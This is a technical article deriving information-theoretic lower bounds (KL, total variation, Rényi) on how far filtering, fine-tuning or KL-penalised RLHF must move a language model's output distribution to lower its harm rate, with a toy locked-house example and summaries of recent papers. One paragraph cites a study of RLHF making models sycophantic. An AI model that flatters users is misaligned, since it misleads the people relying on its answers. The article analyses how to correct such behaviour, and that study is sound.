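# Lower Bounds on How Far a Safety Intervention Must Move a Language Model's Output Distribution

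## How is the distance between two versions of a model measured?

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by drawing from them. Developers who want fewer harmful answers can retrain the model, choose among its drafts, block certain words or filter its output. Each of these methods replaces one set of probabilities with another. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and of differences between probability distributions, sets a minimum size for that change. Lowering the chance of a harmful answer by a given amount requires moving the whole distribution at least a certain distance. This minimum depends on how distance is measured, and which of two models has moved further can also depend on which of the common measures is used.

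### A model as a distribution over responses

A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and whatever text it has produced so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including a special marker that ends the response. A sampler draws one token, appends it and repeats until the end marker turns up. The probability of a whole response y, made of tokens y₁ to y_N, is therefore a product:

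P(y) = P(y₁) · P(y₂ | y₁) · … · P(end | y₁ … y_N)

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings. There are infinitely many such strings, so nobody can list them all, but the distribution follows the same mathematics as any other.

P is the output distribution of the base model, and Q is the output distribution of the modified model, after a safety intervention. B is the set of harmful responses, so the harm rate is p = P(B) before the intervention and q = Q(B) after it. These quantities are all defined for a single prompt. Researchers usually report an average over many prompts, which can hide a large change on a few of them.

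Training produces Q by changing the model's weights. For example, *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first fine-tunes a reasoning model on worked-out refusals, then rewards it for responses that another model grades as safe, consistent and useful. Q can also differ from P without any change to the weights. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) analyses this method alongside training. Constrained decoding sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero at each step and rescales the others. A filter rejects some finished responses, and *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest as the original distribution restricted to what the filter accepts. Since all four methods produce a distribution over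 responses, the same distance measures apply to each.

### Five measures on a toy model

Suppose someone asks how to get into a locked house, and the base model has only four possible responses, of which only the last is harmful. One developer tunes a copy of the model to refuse more often. Another leaves the model unchanged and adds a perfect filter that discards the harmful response and samples again.

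| Response | Base model P | Tuned Q | Filtered Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, call a locksmith" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.500 |
| "Is it your house?" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| "Sorry, I can't help" | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.125 |
| "Sure," then lock-picking instructions | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 |

**Total variation** (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of responses. It equals half the sum of |Q(y) − P(y)| over all responses y and ranges from 0 to 1. The tuned model shifts 0.18 of probability from the harmful response to the refusal, so its TV from the base model is 0.18.

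**Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence**, written KL(Q‖P), is the average of ln(Q(y)/P(y)) over responses drawn from Q, measured in nats. Two of the tuned model's ratios are 1 and contribute nothing. The others give 0.28 · ln 2.8 + 0.02 · ln 0.1 = 0.242. Swapping the arguments changes the result, because KL(P‖Q) averages ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over the base model's responses, which gives 0.358. Developers normally penalise KL(Q‖P) in training.

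**Chi-squared divergence** is the average, under P, of the squared difference between Q(y)/P(y) and 1. For the tuned model, it equals 0.1 · 1.8² + 0.2 · 0.9² = 0.486.

**Rényi divergence** is a whole family, indexed by an order α:

D_α(Q‖P) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ Q(y)^α P(y)^(1−α)

The formula breaks down at α = 1, but as α approaches 1 from below the values approach KL(Q‖P), so KL fills the gap. At α = 2 the divergence is ln(1 + chi-squared). Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove that it never decreases as α grows. (They use the letters P and Q the other way round, and their total variation is twice the one here.)

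**Max-divergence** is the limit of infinite order, the log of the largest ratio Q(y)/P(y). It is ln 2.8 = 1.030 for the tuned model.

| Measure | Tuned Q | Filtered Q |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.180 | 0.200 |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.242 | 0.223 |
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.358 | infinite |
| Chi-squared | 0.486 | 0.250 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.396 | 0.223 |
| Max-divergence | 1.030 | 0.223 |

The filtered model has moved further by TV, but the tuned model has moved further by KL(Q‖P), even though it still gives the harmful response one time in fifty. The tuned model's max-divergence comes entirely from the refusal, which became 2.8 times as likely. The tenfold cut in the harmful response does not count towards it, because only ratios above 1 can set the maximum. The filtered model's divergence is the same at every Rényi order because its three remaining responses all became 1.25 times as likely. Van Erven and Harremoës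 show that, leaving aside cases where the divergence is infinite, it is the same at every order exactly when one distribution is the other restricted to some set and rescaled.

The high orders matter when an intervention makes a very rare response more likely. Suppose a response has probability one in a billion under P and one in a thousand under Q, with the other responses rescaled to make room. KL(Q‖P) is only about 0.013 nats, but the order-2 divergence is about 6.9 and the max-divergence about 13.8. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use orders above 1 in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* because quantities built on KL can stay small while rare, extreme events dominate the outcome. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains that differential privacy caps the max-divergence between an algorithm's output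 distributions on two datasets that differ in one person's record.

### What happens when a response disappears

The infinite entry in the table comes from the term for the harmful response, to which the filtered model gives probability 0. In KL(P‖Q), this term is 0.2 · ln(0.2/0), which is infinite. In KL(Q‖P), it is 0 · ln(0/0.2), which counts as 0 because x ln x approaches 0 as x does.

Suppose an observer is trying to tell from a model's responses whether it is the base model or the filtered one. If it is the filtered model, the base model could also have written every response, so evidence of the filter builds up only gradually. If it is the base model, lock-picking instructions will eventually appear, which proves that no perfect filter is in place.

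Removing a response outright makes KL(P‖Q) infinite, however unlikely the response was. If the harmful response had a probability of one in a million, the TV after removing it would be only one in a million. A lower bound on KL(P‖Q) is therefore of little use for methods that remove responses outright, and the bounds that distinguish between these methods use KL(Q‖P). KL(Q‖P) can also be infinite, when the modified model can produce a response that the base model cannot.

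### Grouping responses cannot increase the distance

None of these quantities can be computed in full for a real model, but anyone can estimate the harm rates p and q by sampling. The data-processing inequality connects these quantities to the harm rates. It is the theorem that grouping or summarising responses cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. Here the only grouping needed is the split into harmful and harmless responses.

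For a harmful response y, write Q(y) as q times the probability of y among Q's harmful responses, and P(y) likewise with p. Then ln Q(y)/P(y) splits into ln(q/p) plus the log ratio inside the harmful group. Harmless responses split the same way, with 1 − q and 1 − p. Averaging over Q gives

KL(Q‖P) = kl(q, p) + q · (KL inside the harmful group) + (1 − q) · (KL inside the harmless group)

where kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) is the KL divergence between two biased coins. *Complete Diagrammatic Axiomatisations of Relative Entropy* (2026) builds on this identity as one of its basic rules. A KL divergence is never negative: since ln x ≤ x − 1, the sum of Q(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)) is at most the sum of P(y) − Q(y) over the responses Q can produce, which is at most 0. Dropping the two inner terms leaves

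KL(Q‖P) ≥ kl(q, p)

In the toy model, kl(0.02, 0.2) is 0.153 nats and the tuned model's full divergence is 0.242. The harmful group has only one member, so there is no probability to redistribute within it. The remaining 0.089 nats therefore come from the harmless group, where the tuned model shifted probability from locksmith advice and questions to refusals, which did not affect the harm rate.

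The other measures obey the same rule. TV does because B is one of the sets over which TV takes its maximum, so |q − p| ≤ TV. A more general argument covers KL, TV and chi-squared together. The ratio q/p is the average of Q(y)/P(y) over the harmful responses, weighted by P, and a convex function of an average never exceeds the average of the function. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, state the result for every divergence built from a convex function in this way, and van Erven and Harremoës prove it for every Rényi order.

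Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that the inequality also holds when a classifier scores the harm in each response from 0 to 1 instead of labeling it yes or no, with the average scores replacing q and p. To prove this, they draw a threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and flag the response if its score reaches the threshold. The chance of a flag is then the average score. The threshold has the same distribution under both models, so it adds nothing to the divergence.

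### From KL to total variation

Pinsker's inequality converts one measure into the other:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(Q‖P) / 2)

For the tuned model, Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.348 on a true TV of 0.18, so the conversion is loose even in a small example. Once KL reaches 2 nats, the bound is at least 1 and gives no information, because TV never exceeds 1. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) also presents the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), whose bound stays below 1 for any finite KL.

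No similar inequality gives an upper bound on KL(P‖Q) in terms of TV. For the filter above, TV is one in a million but KL(P‖Q) is infinite.

### Splitting the distance token by token

The log of a product is a sum of logs, so the KL divergence between two models breaks up along the response. This is the chain rule:

KL(Q‖P) = Σₜ average over Q's prefixes of KL(Q(next token | prefix) ‖ P(next token | prefix))

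A prefix is the text before position t, and each prefix is weighted by the probability that Q produces it. In the toy model, two of the four responses open with "Sure". The tuned model lowers the chance of that opening from 0.60 to 0.42 and raises the chance of "Sorry" from 0.10 to 0.28. The first token therefore contributes 0.138 nats to the divergence. After "Sure", the base model goes on to the lock-picking instructions one time in three, while the tuned model does so about one time in twenty-one. The divergence there is 0.247 nats, but the tuned model reaches that point only 42% of the time, so it adds 0.104. The two parts sum to 0.242 nats, which equals the divergence computed over whole responses.

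The chain rule also makes measurement practical. The obvious estimate draws responses from Q and averages ln Q(y)/P(y). It is right on average but noisy, and can even be negative. Amini and colleagues instead compute the next-token KL exactly at every position of each sampled response and add these up. They tested both methods on GPT-2, an early language model, and a version of it fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, with 4,000 samples for each of 512 openings. Both methods gave a divergence of 6.76 nats, but the exact-per-token method reduced the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate from 0.16 to 0.11. Even this modest change of tone produced a KL too large to reveal much about TV, since at 6.76 nats Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound and Bretagnolle–Huber limits TV only to 0.9994.

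In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, with and without a safety instruction in its prompt. On 500 harmful requests, the per-token divergence between the two versions spiked within the first 10 tokens of the response and decayed after position 30. Openers such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly" accounted for much of this divergence. The per-token figures average the two directions of KL along responses from the model without the instruction, so they do not add up to KL(Q‖P). They are still decent evidence of where in a response the two versions differ, and they fit the idea that the choice between complying and refusing is made early.

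### Lower bounds and upper bounds

The inequality KL(Q‖P) ≥ kl(q, p) has two uses, and it is easy to confuse them.

The lower bound gives the smallest distance from the base model at which a model can meet a given safety target. This distance is called the minimum divergence for that target. For example, any model that cuts the harm rate from 0.2 to 0.02 must be at least 0.153 nats from the base model. This holds for training, filtering and any method not yet invented.

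The bound can also be used to limit an intervention's effect, given the distance. If a developer keeps KL(Q‖P) below 0.02 nats, a harm rate of 0.2 cannot fall below about 0.124. For the same KL limit, Pinsker's inequality gives a weaker bound of 0.10. Capping the KL divergence also limits how much worse the model can get.

Upper bounds apply to useful behaviour as well as to harm. Lee and colleagues show that when a filter accepts a share a of the base model's responses, the average of any score between 0 and 1 changes by at most 1 − a. If a filter accepts 98% of answers to harmless maths questions, the share of correct answers among those accepted differs from the original share by at most two percentage points. A model fine-tuned to imitate the accepted answers may drift further, because it imitates them imperfectly. Mroueh gives a similar bound in terms of KL divergence. If rewards lie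 between −M and M, the average reward can rise by at most M√(2·KL). Most reward models have no such limits on their scores, so Mroueh also derives a bound of the same form assuming that extreme rewards are rare enough under the base model.

Moving at least as far as the lower bound is necessary for a given safety gain but does not guarantee it. The tuned model had to move at least 0.153 nats to become as safe as it did, but a model can also move that distance by giving lock-picking instructions more often.

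## What is the smallest change that lowers the chance of harmful output?

Any model with harm rate q lies at least p − q from the base model in TV and at least kl(q, p) from it in KL divergence. One such model meets both limits exactly, so neither can be raised. It also meets the corresponding limit for every Rényi order.

### The closest model with a given harm rate

To build this model, multiply the base model's probability for each harmful response by q/p and its probability for each harmless response by (1 − q)/(1 − p):

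Q\*(y) = (q/p) · P(y) for y in B

Q\*(y) = ((1 − q)/(1 − p)) · P(y) for all other y

After the reweighting, the harmful responses have total probability q and the harmless ones 1 − q, and the responses within each group keep their relative proportions. In the locked-house example, the base model gives lock-picking instructions with probability 0.20. To reach a harm rate of 0.02, the reweighting divides that probability by ten and multiplies the other three by 0.98/0.80 = 1.225. Locksmith advice rises from 0.40 to 0.49, the question about ownership from 0.30 to 0.3675, and the refusal from 0.10 to 0.1225.

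Splitting responses into harmful and harmless discards information only if the ratio Q(y)/P(y) varies inside one of the groups. Under Q\* the ratio takes just two values, one per group, so the split discards nothing. Every divergence built from these ratios then equals its two-outcome value, which the data-processing inequality makes the minimum. For TV and KL, that value is p − q and kl(q, p). For Rényi divergence, the bound is

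D_α(Q‖P) ≥ 1/(α − 1) · ln[q^α p^(1−α) + (1 − q)^α (1 − p)^(1−α)]

As α grows, the right-hand side approaches ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), the smallest possible max-divergence. The table compares Q\* with the tuned model, which has the same harm rate of 0.02.

| Measure | Closest model Q\* | Tuned Q |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.153 | 0.242 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.184 | 0.396 |
| Max-divergence | 0.203 | 1.030 |

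The two models have the same TV. Any model with harm rate q reaches the TV minimum if it makes no harmful response more likely and no harmless response less likely, so TV doesn't depend on which harmless responses gain probability. To reach the KL minimum, a model must also keep the original proportions among harmful responses and among harmless ones, and Q\* is the only model with harm rate q that does.

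The minimum is the same whether the target is a harm rate of exactly q or at most q, because kl(q, p) grows as q falls further below p. It grows slowly at first: halving a harm rate of 0.2 takes at least 0.037 nats, while removing the harm entirely takes at least 0.223, about six times as much.

### Removing harm altogether

At q = 0, the reweighting sets the probability of every harmful response to zero and divides every other probability by 1 − p. This gives the safe-conditioned distribution S, whose TV distance from the base model is p.

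The ratio S(y)/P(y) is 1/(1 − p) for every response that S can produce, so its logarithm is always −ln(1 − p). The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm and the max-divergence is its largest value, so both equal −ln(1 − p). For any other order α, the sum inside the Rényi formula is (1 − p)^(1−α). Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives the same value. Van Erven and Harremoës use this result as their first example of a Rényi divergence.

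An exact identity gives the distance of every other harmless model. Suppose Q never produces a harmful response. For harmless responses, P(y) = (1 − p) · S(y), so ln Q(y)/P(y) equals −ln(1 − p) plus ln Q(y)/S(y). Averaging over Q gives

KL(Q‖P) = −ln(1 − p) + KL(Q‖S)

The first term is the same for every harmless model, and the second is zero only when Q is S. Lee and colleagues prove this identity for responses that pass a safety filter and use the second term to compare sources of safety training data. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) proves it for any yes-or-no constraint on a model's output, such as including a certain word.

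The second term can be large. A model that always answers "Sorry, I can't help" is as harmless as S, but its KL divergence from the base model is ln(1/0.10) = 2.303 nats. Removing the lock-picking instructions requires 0.223 nats of this. The other 2.079 nats come from also removing the locksmith advice and the question.

Kim and colleagues treat S as the ideal target because it preserves relative likelihoods. If one permitted sentence is a hundred times as likely as another under the base model, it is still a hundred times as likely under S. They argue that S therefore does not distort the model's knowledge and reasoning across the permitted responses. However, S also keeps habits a developer might want to change. In the locked-house example, the probability of a refusal rises only from 0.10 to 0.125. A developer who wants the model to refuse such requests must move its output distribution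 further than the minimum.

In practice, q = 0 is an ideal. Kim and colleagues note that standard fine-tuning never brings a token's probability to exactly zero, so every response the base model could give remains possible. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) reports that giving filters more compute lowered the harm rate, but that the rate levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter tested. The formula for q = 0 still gives a good estimate of the minimum change needed to reach a very low harm rate. From p = 0.2, reaching 0.001 takes at least 0.217 nats, compared with 0.223 for reaching zero.

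### How far a model must move

The table gives the minimum KL divergence for cutting the harm rate tenfold and for removing harmful output completely. The last column shows the weaker lower bound for complete removal that follows from Pinsker's inequality. For complete removal, the minimum TV is p.

| Base harm rate p | KL, tenfold cut | KL, removal: −ln(1 − p) | Pinsker: 2p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.0010 | 0.000002 |
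| 0.01 | 0.0067 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.105 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| 0.99 | 3.83 | 4.61 | 1.96 |
| 0.999 | 5.89 | 6.91 | 2.00 |

Removing rare harmful responses barely changes the output distribution. When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is nearly equal to p, so removing a response that appears once in a hundred samples moves the distribution by about 0.01 nats. The other 99% of responses become about 1% more likely. These figures measure only distance, and finding the rare harmful responses may still be difficult.

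Eliminating harmful responses requires a larger change the more likely they are. If 99% of responses are harmful, the harmless 1% must become a hundred times as likely, which takes 4.6 nats. Each further nine in p (0.999, 0.9999 and so on) adds about 2.3 nats. At p = 1 the minimum is infinite, because the base model has no harmless responses to make more likely.

The minimum change does not depend on the length of the response, so removing a harmful essay requires no more movement than removing a harmful sentence of the same probability. Ordinary fine-tuning can easily exceed these minimums. GPT-2 moved 6.76 nats when tuned to write positive film reviews, a distance that would be enough to eliminate a behaviour that the base model showed 99.88% of the time.

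Measured harm rates span much of the range in the table. Lee and colleagues found that, before safety training, the small reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful responses to 68% of the requests in HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts. The larger Qwen3-4B gave harmful responses to 8% of the prompts in StrongReject, another such set. Making these models completely harmless on those prompts would take an average of at least 1.15 nats for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.087 nats for Qwen3-4B. The true averages could be much higher if the harm is concentrated in a few prompts, because −ln(1 − p) rises more steeply as p increases.

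Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound of 2(p − q)² on KL(Q‖P). For removing a behaviour with p = 0.01, this bound is 50 times too small. For removing near-certain behaviour, it levels off at 2 nats, while the true minimum grows without limit. Even at its best, near p = 0.7, it gives only 81% of the true minimum. In Lee and colleagues' proof, the looseness comes from replacing the second derivative in q of the exact two-outcome divergence, 1/(q(1 − q)), with its lowest value, 4. The derivative equals 4 at q = 0.5 but is about 101 at q = 0.01. Pinsker's inequality is useful when only the total variation distance is known, but if p and q are both known, the exact formula is just as easy to calculate.

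### Information projection

The general theory behind these results comes from Csiszar (1975), who asked in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* which member of a set of distributions is closest in KL divergence to a given starting distribution. The closest member is called the I-projection, or information projection, of the starting distribution onto the set. If the set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, there is at most one I-projection. The models with harm rate q form a convex set, since mixing two of them produces another model with the same harm rate.

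Csiszar also gave the form of the projection when the set fixes the average of some function f. A member of the set is the projection if its probabilities are proportional to P(y) · exp(t · f(y)) for some number t. For harm, f is 1 on harmful responses and 0 on the rest, so the exponential takes only two values, and the projection is Q\*. The number t is the change in the log odds of harm, where the odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If the probability of harm falls from 0.2 to 0.02, t is about −2.5. As q approaches 0, t falls without limit and Q\* approaches S.

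For sets of this kind, Csiszar proved an analogue of Pythagoras' theorem in which KL divergence plays the part of squared distance:

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖Q\*) + KL(Q\*‖P)

This holds for every Q with harm rate q. For the tuned model, it gives 0.242 = 0.089 + 0.153. The identity for harmless models is the special case where Q\* is S.

The same method works for graded scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies models that learn from human feedback to agree with users too readily. It derives the policy closest to the trained one among those no more sycophantic, on average, than the base model. If the trained policy already meets this limit, it stays the same. Otherwise, the solution multiplies each response's probability by a factor that decreases exponentially with the response's sycophancy score. With a yes-or-no score, this is the two-group reweighting applied to the trained policy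 instead of the base model.

### What recent papers do with the bound

The formula applies to any division of responses into two groups. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use it in *Mining or Synthesis?* for correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. If a model solves a problem once in N attempts, raising its success rate to η requires a KL divergence of at least roughly η ln N − H(η), where H(η) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability η. For a 90% success rate, the exact minimum is 0.37 nats if the model started at one success in two attempts and 2.18 nats if it started at one in sixteen.

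Rao and colleagues take this as a reason to train on corrected versions of failed attempts instead of solutions that turn up only after many attempts. On five maths benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 22.2% with their method and 20.7% when trained on solutions selected from 16 attempts. The bound gives only limited support to their explanation, because it depends on the success rates before and after training, not on where the training examples came from. The same minimum applies to a model that learns to solve the same problem from a corrected attempt. Errors in the automatic checker are a more direct explanation. Human graders judged 28% of the accepted solutions wrong for problems that needed two attempts, and 49% for those that needed five to eight.

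Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the bound to a safety-trained model that a company uses for business decisions. The model favours one of two options, and the company wants it to favour the other when circumstances change. Lowering the favoured option's probability to one half requires a shift of at least 0.51 nats if it started at 0.90, 1.61 nats if it started at 0.99 and 2.76 nats if it started at 0.999. The formula has no term for whether the favoured option is good, so the minimum shift needed to replace a strong default is the same whether the default is harmful or protective.

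Park assumes that the vendor's training limits how far prompts can move the model, and represents this limit as a KL budget. In tests on 20 two-option scenarios, a safety-trained version of Llama was substantially less able to change its recommendation than the version before that training. This result is consistent with a budget but does not establish that one exists. The thresholds follow from the mathematics. Park offers the budget as a diagnostic and makes no claim about how vendors constrain their models.

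*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) interprets the same divergence as a quantity of information. If only a small share ε of outcomes is safe, making a safe outcome happen with probability v requires a divergence of about v · ln(1/ε). For representative cases, the paper shows that this equals v times the information about the true objective needed to identify a safe outcome. On this interpretation, removing near-certain harm requires a large divergence because so little of what the base model produces is safe, and the intervention has to supply the information that identifies the safe outcomes.

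### A large enough move can still go wrong

Meeting the bound is necessary for safety but not sufficient, and a KL measurement alone cannot show whether harmful output became more or less likely. Lowering the probability of the lock-picking instructions from 0.2 to 0 requires a KL divergence of at least ln 1.25 ≈ 0.223 nats, and so does raising it from 0.2 to 0.5.

A similar ambiguity affects the safety measure in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies groups of AI agents that learn from their own output. Wang and colleagues measure loss of safety by the KL divergence of an ideal, human-aligned distribution from the agents' current one. The ideal distribution gives nearly all its probability to a set of safe responses, so the two-outcome formula gives a lower bound on the divergence when the agents produce unsafe responses. But Wang and colleagues also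 split the divergence exactly, and part of it comes from differences in how the two distributions spread probability among the safe responses. Agents that begin to repeat a few harmless phrases could therefore move away from the ideal without becoming more likely to cause harm.

### Who decides what counts as harmful

Every figure above depends on the set B, and the mathematics does not determine which responses belong in it. Adding responses to B can only raise p, and with it the minimum change. In the locked-house example, a developer who objects only to the lock-picking instructions faces a minimum of 0.223 nats. A stricter developer might count every answer except a refusal as harmful, which raises p to 0.9 and the minimum to 2.303 nats. The model that always refuses is then the closest harmless model, whereas under the first definition it was 2.079 nats beyond the minimum.

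In practice, a classifier often determines which outputs count as harmful. Lee and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-8B, which Meta built to label unsafe text, to screen responses to benign prompts. It rejected 11.0% of responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and 0.6% from Qwen3-4B. Removing the rejected responses therefore requires an average shift of at least 0.117 nats in the first model's output distribution and 0.006 nats in the second's. Some of these responses may have been unsafe and others safe, but all of them count towards the minimum.

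Sometimes a safety rule excludes the right answer. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) considers a model that estimates the probability that a patient needs urgent care, under a rule that caps the estimate in certain contexts. When the true probability is above the cap, the closest permitted estimate is the cap. If the true probability is 0.8 and the cap is 0.5, the two-outcome divergence between them is 0.193 nats, which measures the information the clinician loses because of the rule.

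People can also disagree about B even if they agree on the mathematics. Wang and colleagues assume that a single distribution represents human safety standards, but they don't assume that anyone can write it down or sample from it. Park points out that the vendor of a commercial model decides whose values apply, and that companies using the model can neither see nor renegotiate that decision. A company that would draw the boundary of B elsewhere would have a different p and q for the same model, and so a different minimum change.

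## How much can training with a KL penalty reduce harm?

On paper, training can reach the closest model Q\* exactly. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Training then adjusts the language model's weights so that its responses earn higher scores. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard form as reward minus β times the KL divergence, so training maximises

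(average reward under Q) − β · KL(Q‖P)

The penalty weight β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) says the penalty is meant to prevent language drift, over-optimisation of the reward and the loss of earlier abilities.

### The best model under the penalty

Let r(y) be the reward for response y, and let Z be the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the base model's responses. The model that maximises the objective is

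Q_β(y) = P(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

This operation, called exponential tilting, multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. A large β barely changes the base model's distribution, while a small β strongly favours high-reward responses.

To see why this model is the best, take logarithms and rearrange to get r(y) = β ln(Q_β(y)/P(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective gives, for any model Q,

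(average reward under Q) − β · KL(Q‖P) = β ln Z − β · KL(Q‖Q_β)

The first term on the right is the same for every Q. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when Q is Q_β. A model with a divergence of one nat from Q_β therefore scores β below the optimum.

Some developers set a hard KL budget instead of a penalty. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, explain that the two problems are equivalent, because each budget corresponds to some β. Varying β therefore gives the highest average reward any method can reach within each KL budget.

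### A penalty for harm

Suppose the reward is −c for a harmful response and 0 for any other. Tilting then multiplies every harmful probability by exp(−c/β) before rescaling, so the odds of harm change by the same factor:

q/(1 − q) = exp(−c/β) · p/(1 − p)

Responses within each group keep their relative proportions, so Q_β is Q\*, the model closest to the original among all those with the same harm rate.

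The table shows the harm rate and KL divergence at the optimum for two base models, one harmful half the time and the other 99% of the time.

| c/β | q from p = 0.5 | KL | q from p = 0.99 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.111 | 0.973 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.502 | 0.831 | 0.331 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.653 | 0.400 | 2.09 |
| 6.9 | 0.0010 | 0.685 | 0.090 | 3.89 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.693 | 0.0045 | 4.56 |

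To cut a harm rate of 0.5 to 0.001, a developer needs c/β of about 6.9, so the penalty for one harmful response must equal the penalty for 6.9 nats of divergence. The trained model diverges from the original by only 0.685 nats. The numbers differ because 0.685 is the total divergence, while 6.9 is the rate at which divergence grows per unit of harm reduction at the optimum. Near that point, lowering the harm rate by a further small amount δ adds about δ · c/β nats. This raises the KL penalty by about c · δ, which offsets the decrease in the harm penalty.

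With the same penalty, the second model still produces harmful outputs 9% of the time. Reducing that rate to 0.001 would require a c/β of about 11.5. No finite c/β brings the harm rate to zero, but each increase of 2.3 in c/β cuts the odds of harm by a factor of ten.

### The square-root limit

Most reward models give graded scores, and the limit then depends on how these scores vary under the base model. Mroueh assumes the scores are sub-Gaussian, meaning extreme scores are no more common than under a bell curve. Formally, there is a number σ such that, for every λ, the average of exp(λ(r − mean)) under P is at most exp(λ²σ²/2). A normal distribution with standard deviation σ meets this condition with equality.

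The limit on the gain in average reward follows from the identity above. Since KL(Q‖Q_β) is never negative, the average reward under Q is at most β · KL(Q‖P) + β ln Z. Subtracting the base model's average and applying the sub-Gaussian condition gives

gain ≤ β · KL(Q‖P) + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every positive β, whatever penalty the developer used. The best choice is β = σ/√(2 · KL), which gives

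gain ≤ √(2σ² · KL(Q‖P))

Turned around, this is a lower bound on the change to the model:

KL(Q‖P) ≥ gain²/(2σ²)

Raising the average reward by 1σ therefore takes at least 0.5 nats, by 2σ at least 2 nats, and by 3σ at least 4.5 nats. Mroueh points out that no algorithm can exceed this limit, because it depends only on the base model's rewards. A base model with more high-scoring responses in its tail can have a higher limit. For sub-gamma tails, which are somewhat heavier, the limit becomes √(2σ² · KL) + b · KL, where b measures the extra weight in the tail. With σ = b = 1, the minimum KL for a gain of 3 falls from 4.5 nats to 1.35.

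For yes-or-no harm, the reward spans an interval of length c, so σ can be c/2. The gain is c(p − q), and the lower bound becomes Pinsker's, 2(p − q)². It gives 0.498 nats for the cut from 0.5 to 0.001, where the true minimum is 0.685. The square-root limit is most useful for graded rewards, where no two-outcome formula applies. Monteiro Paes and colleagues confirm that it is exact when the rewards follow normal distributions with the same variance before and after training.

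### When rewards have heavy tails

If extreme rewards are common enough under the base model, KL doesn't limit how much the average reward can rise. Zhang and colleagues describe the tail of the reward distribution by a number θ, where the chance of a reward above t falls roughly like exp(−t^θ). Sub-Gaussian rewards have θ = 2, and tails with θ below 1 are heavy.

If θ = 1/2, the chance of a reward of at least 10,000 is exp(−100). Suppose Q follows the base model 99.9% of the time and draws one of these extreme responses the other 0.1%. Drawing only extreme responses would give a KL divergence of 100 nats, so Q's is at most 0.001 · 100 = 0.1 nats. The average reward rises by about 10. Raising the threshold to one million and cutting the share of extreme responses to 0.01% keeps the KL at or below 0.1 nats but increases the gain to about 100. Higher thresholds with smaller shares can give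 any gain within the same KL limit, so there is no positive minimum KL for a given gain.

Rényi divergences above order 1 do give a limit. The first model above has an order-2 divergence of about 86 nats, because this measure squares the huge probability ratios of the extreme responses. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any order α > 1,

gain ≤ C · (2^(1/θ) · [D_α(Q‖P) + K]^(1/θ) + 2)

where C measures the scale of the rewards and K depends on α and θ. Solving for the divergence gives a lower bound:

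D_α(Q‖P) ≥ ½ · (gain/C − 2)^θ − K

This bound applies to gains above 2C. Its constants make it loose for small gains. A model whose output distribution has not moved has gained nothing, yet the upper limit still allows it a gain of more than 2C. The bound is useful because it rules out an unlimited gain at a fixed divergence.

Zhang and colleagues find that the optimum under a Rényi constraint also differs: it multiplies each probability by (r(y) − t)^(1/(α−1)) rather than by an exponential, and gives probability zero to every response with a reward below the threshold t. At order α = 2, this factor grows only linearly with reward above the threshold, so extreme scores have less influence than under exponential tilting.

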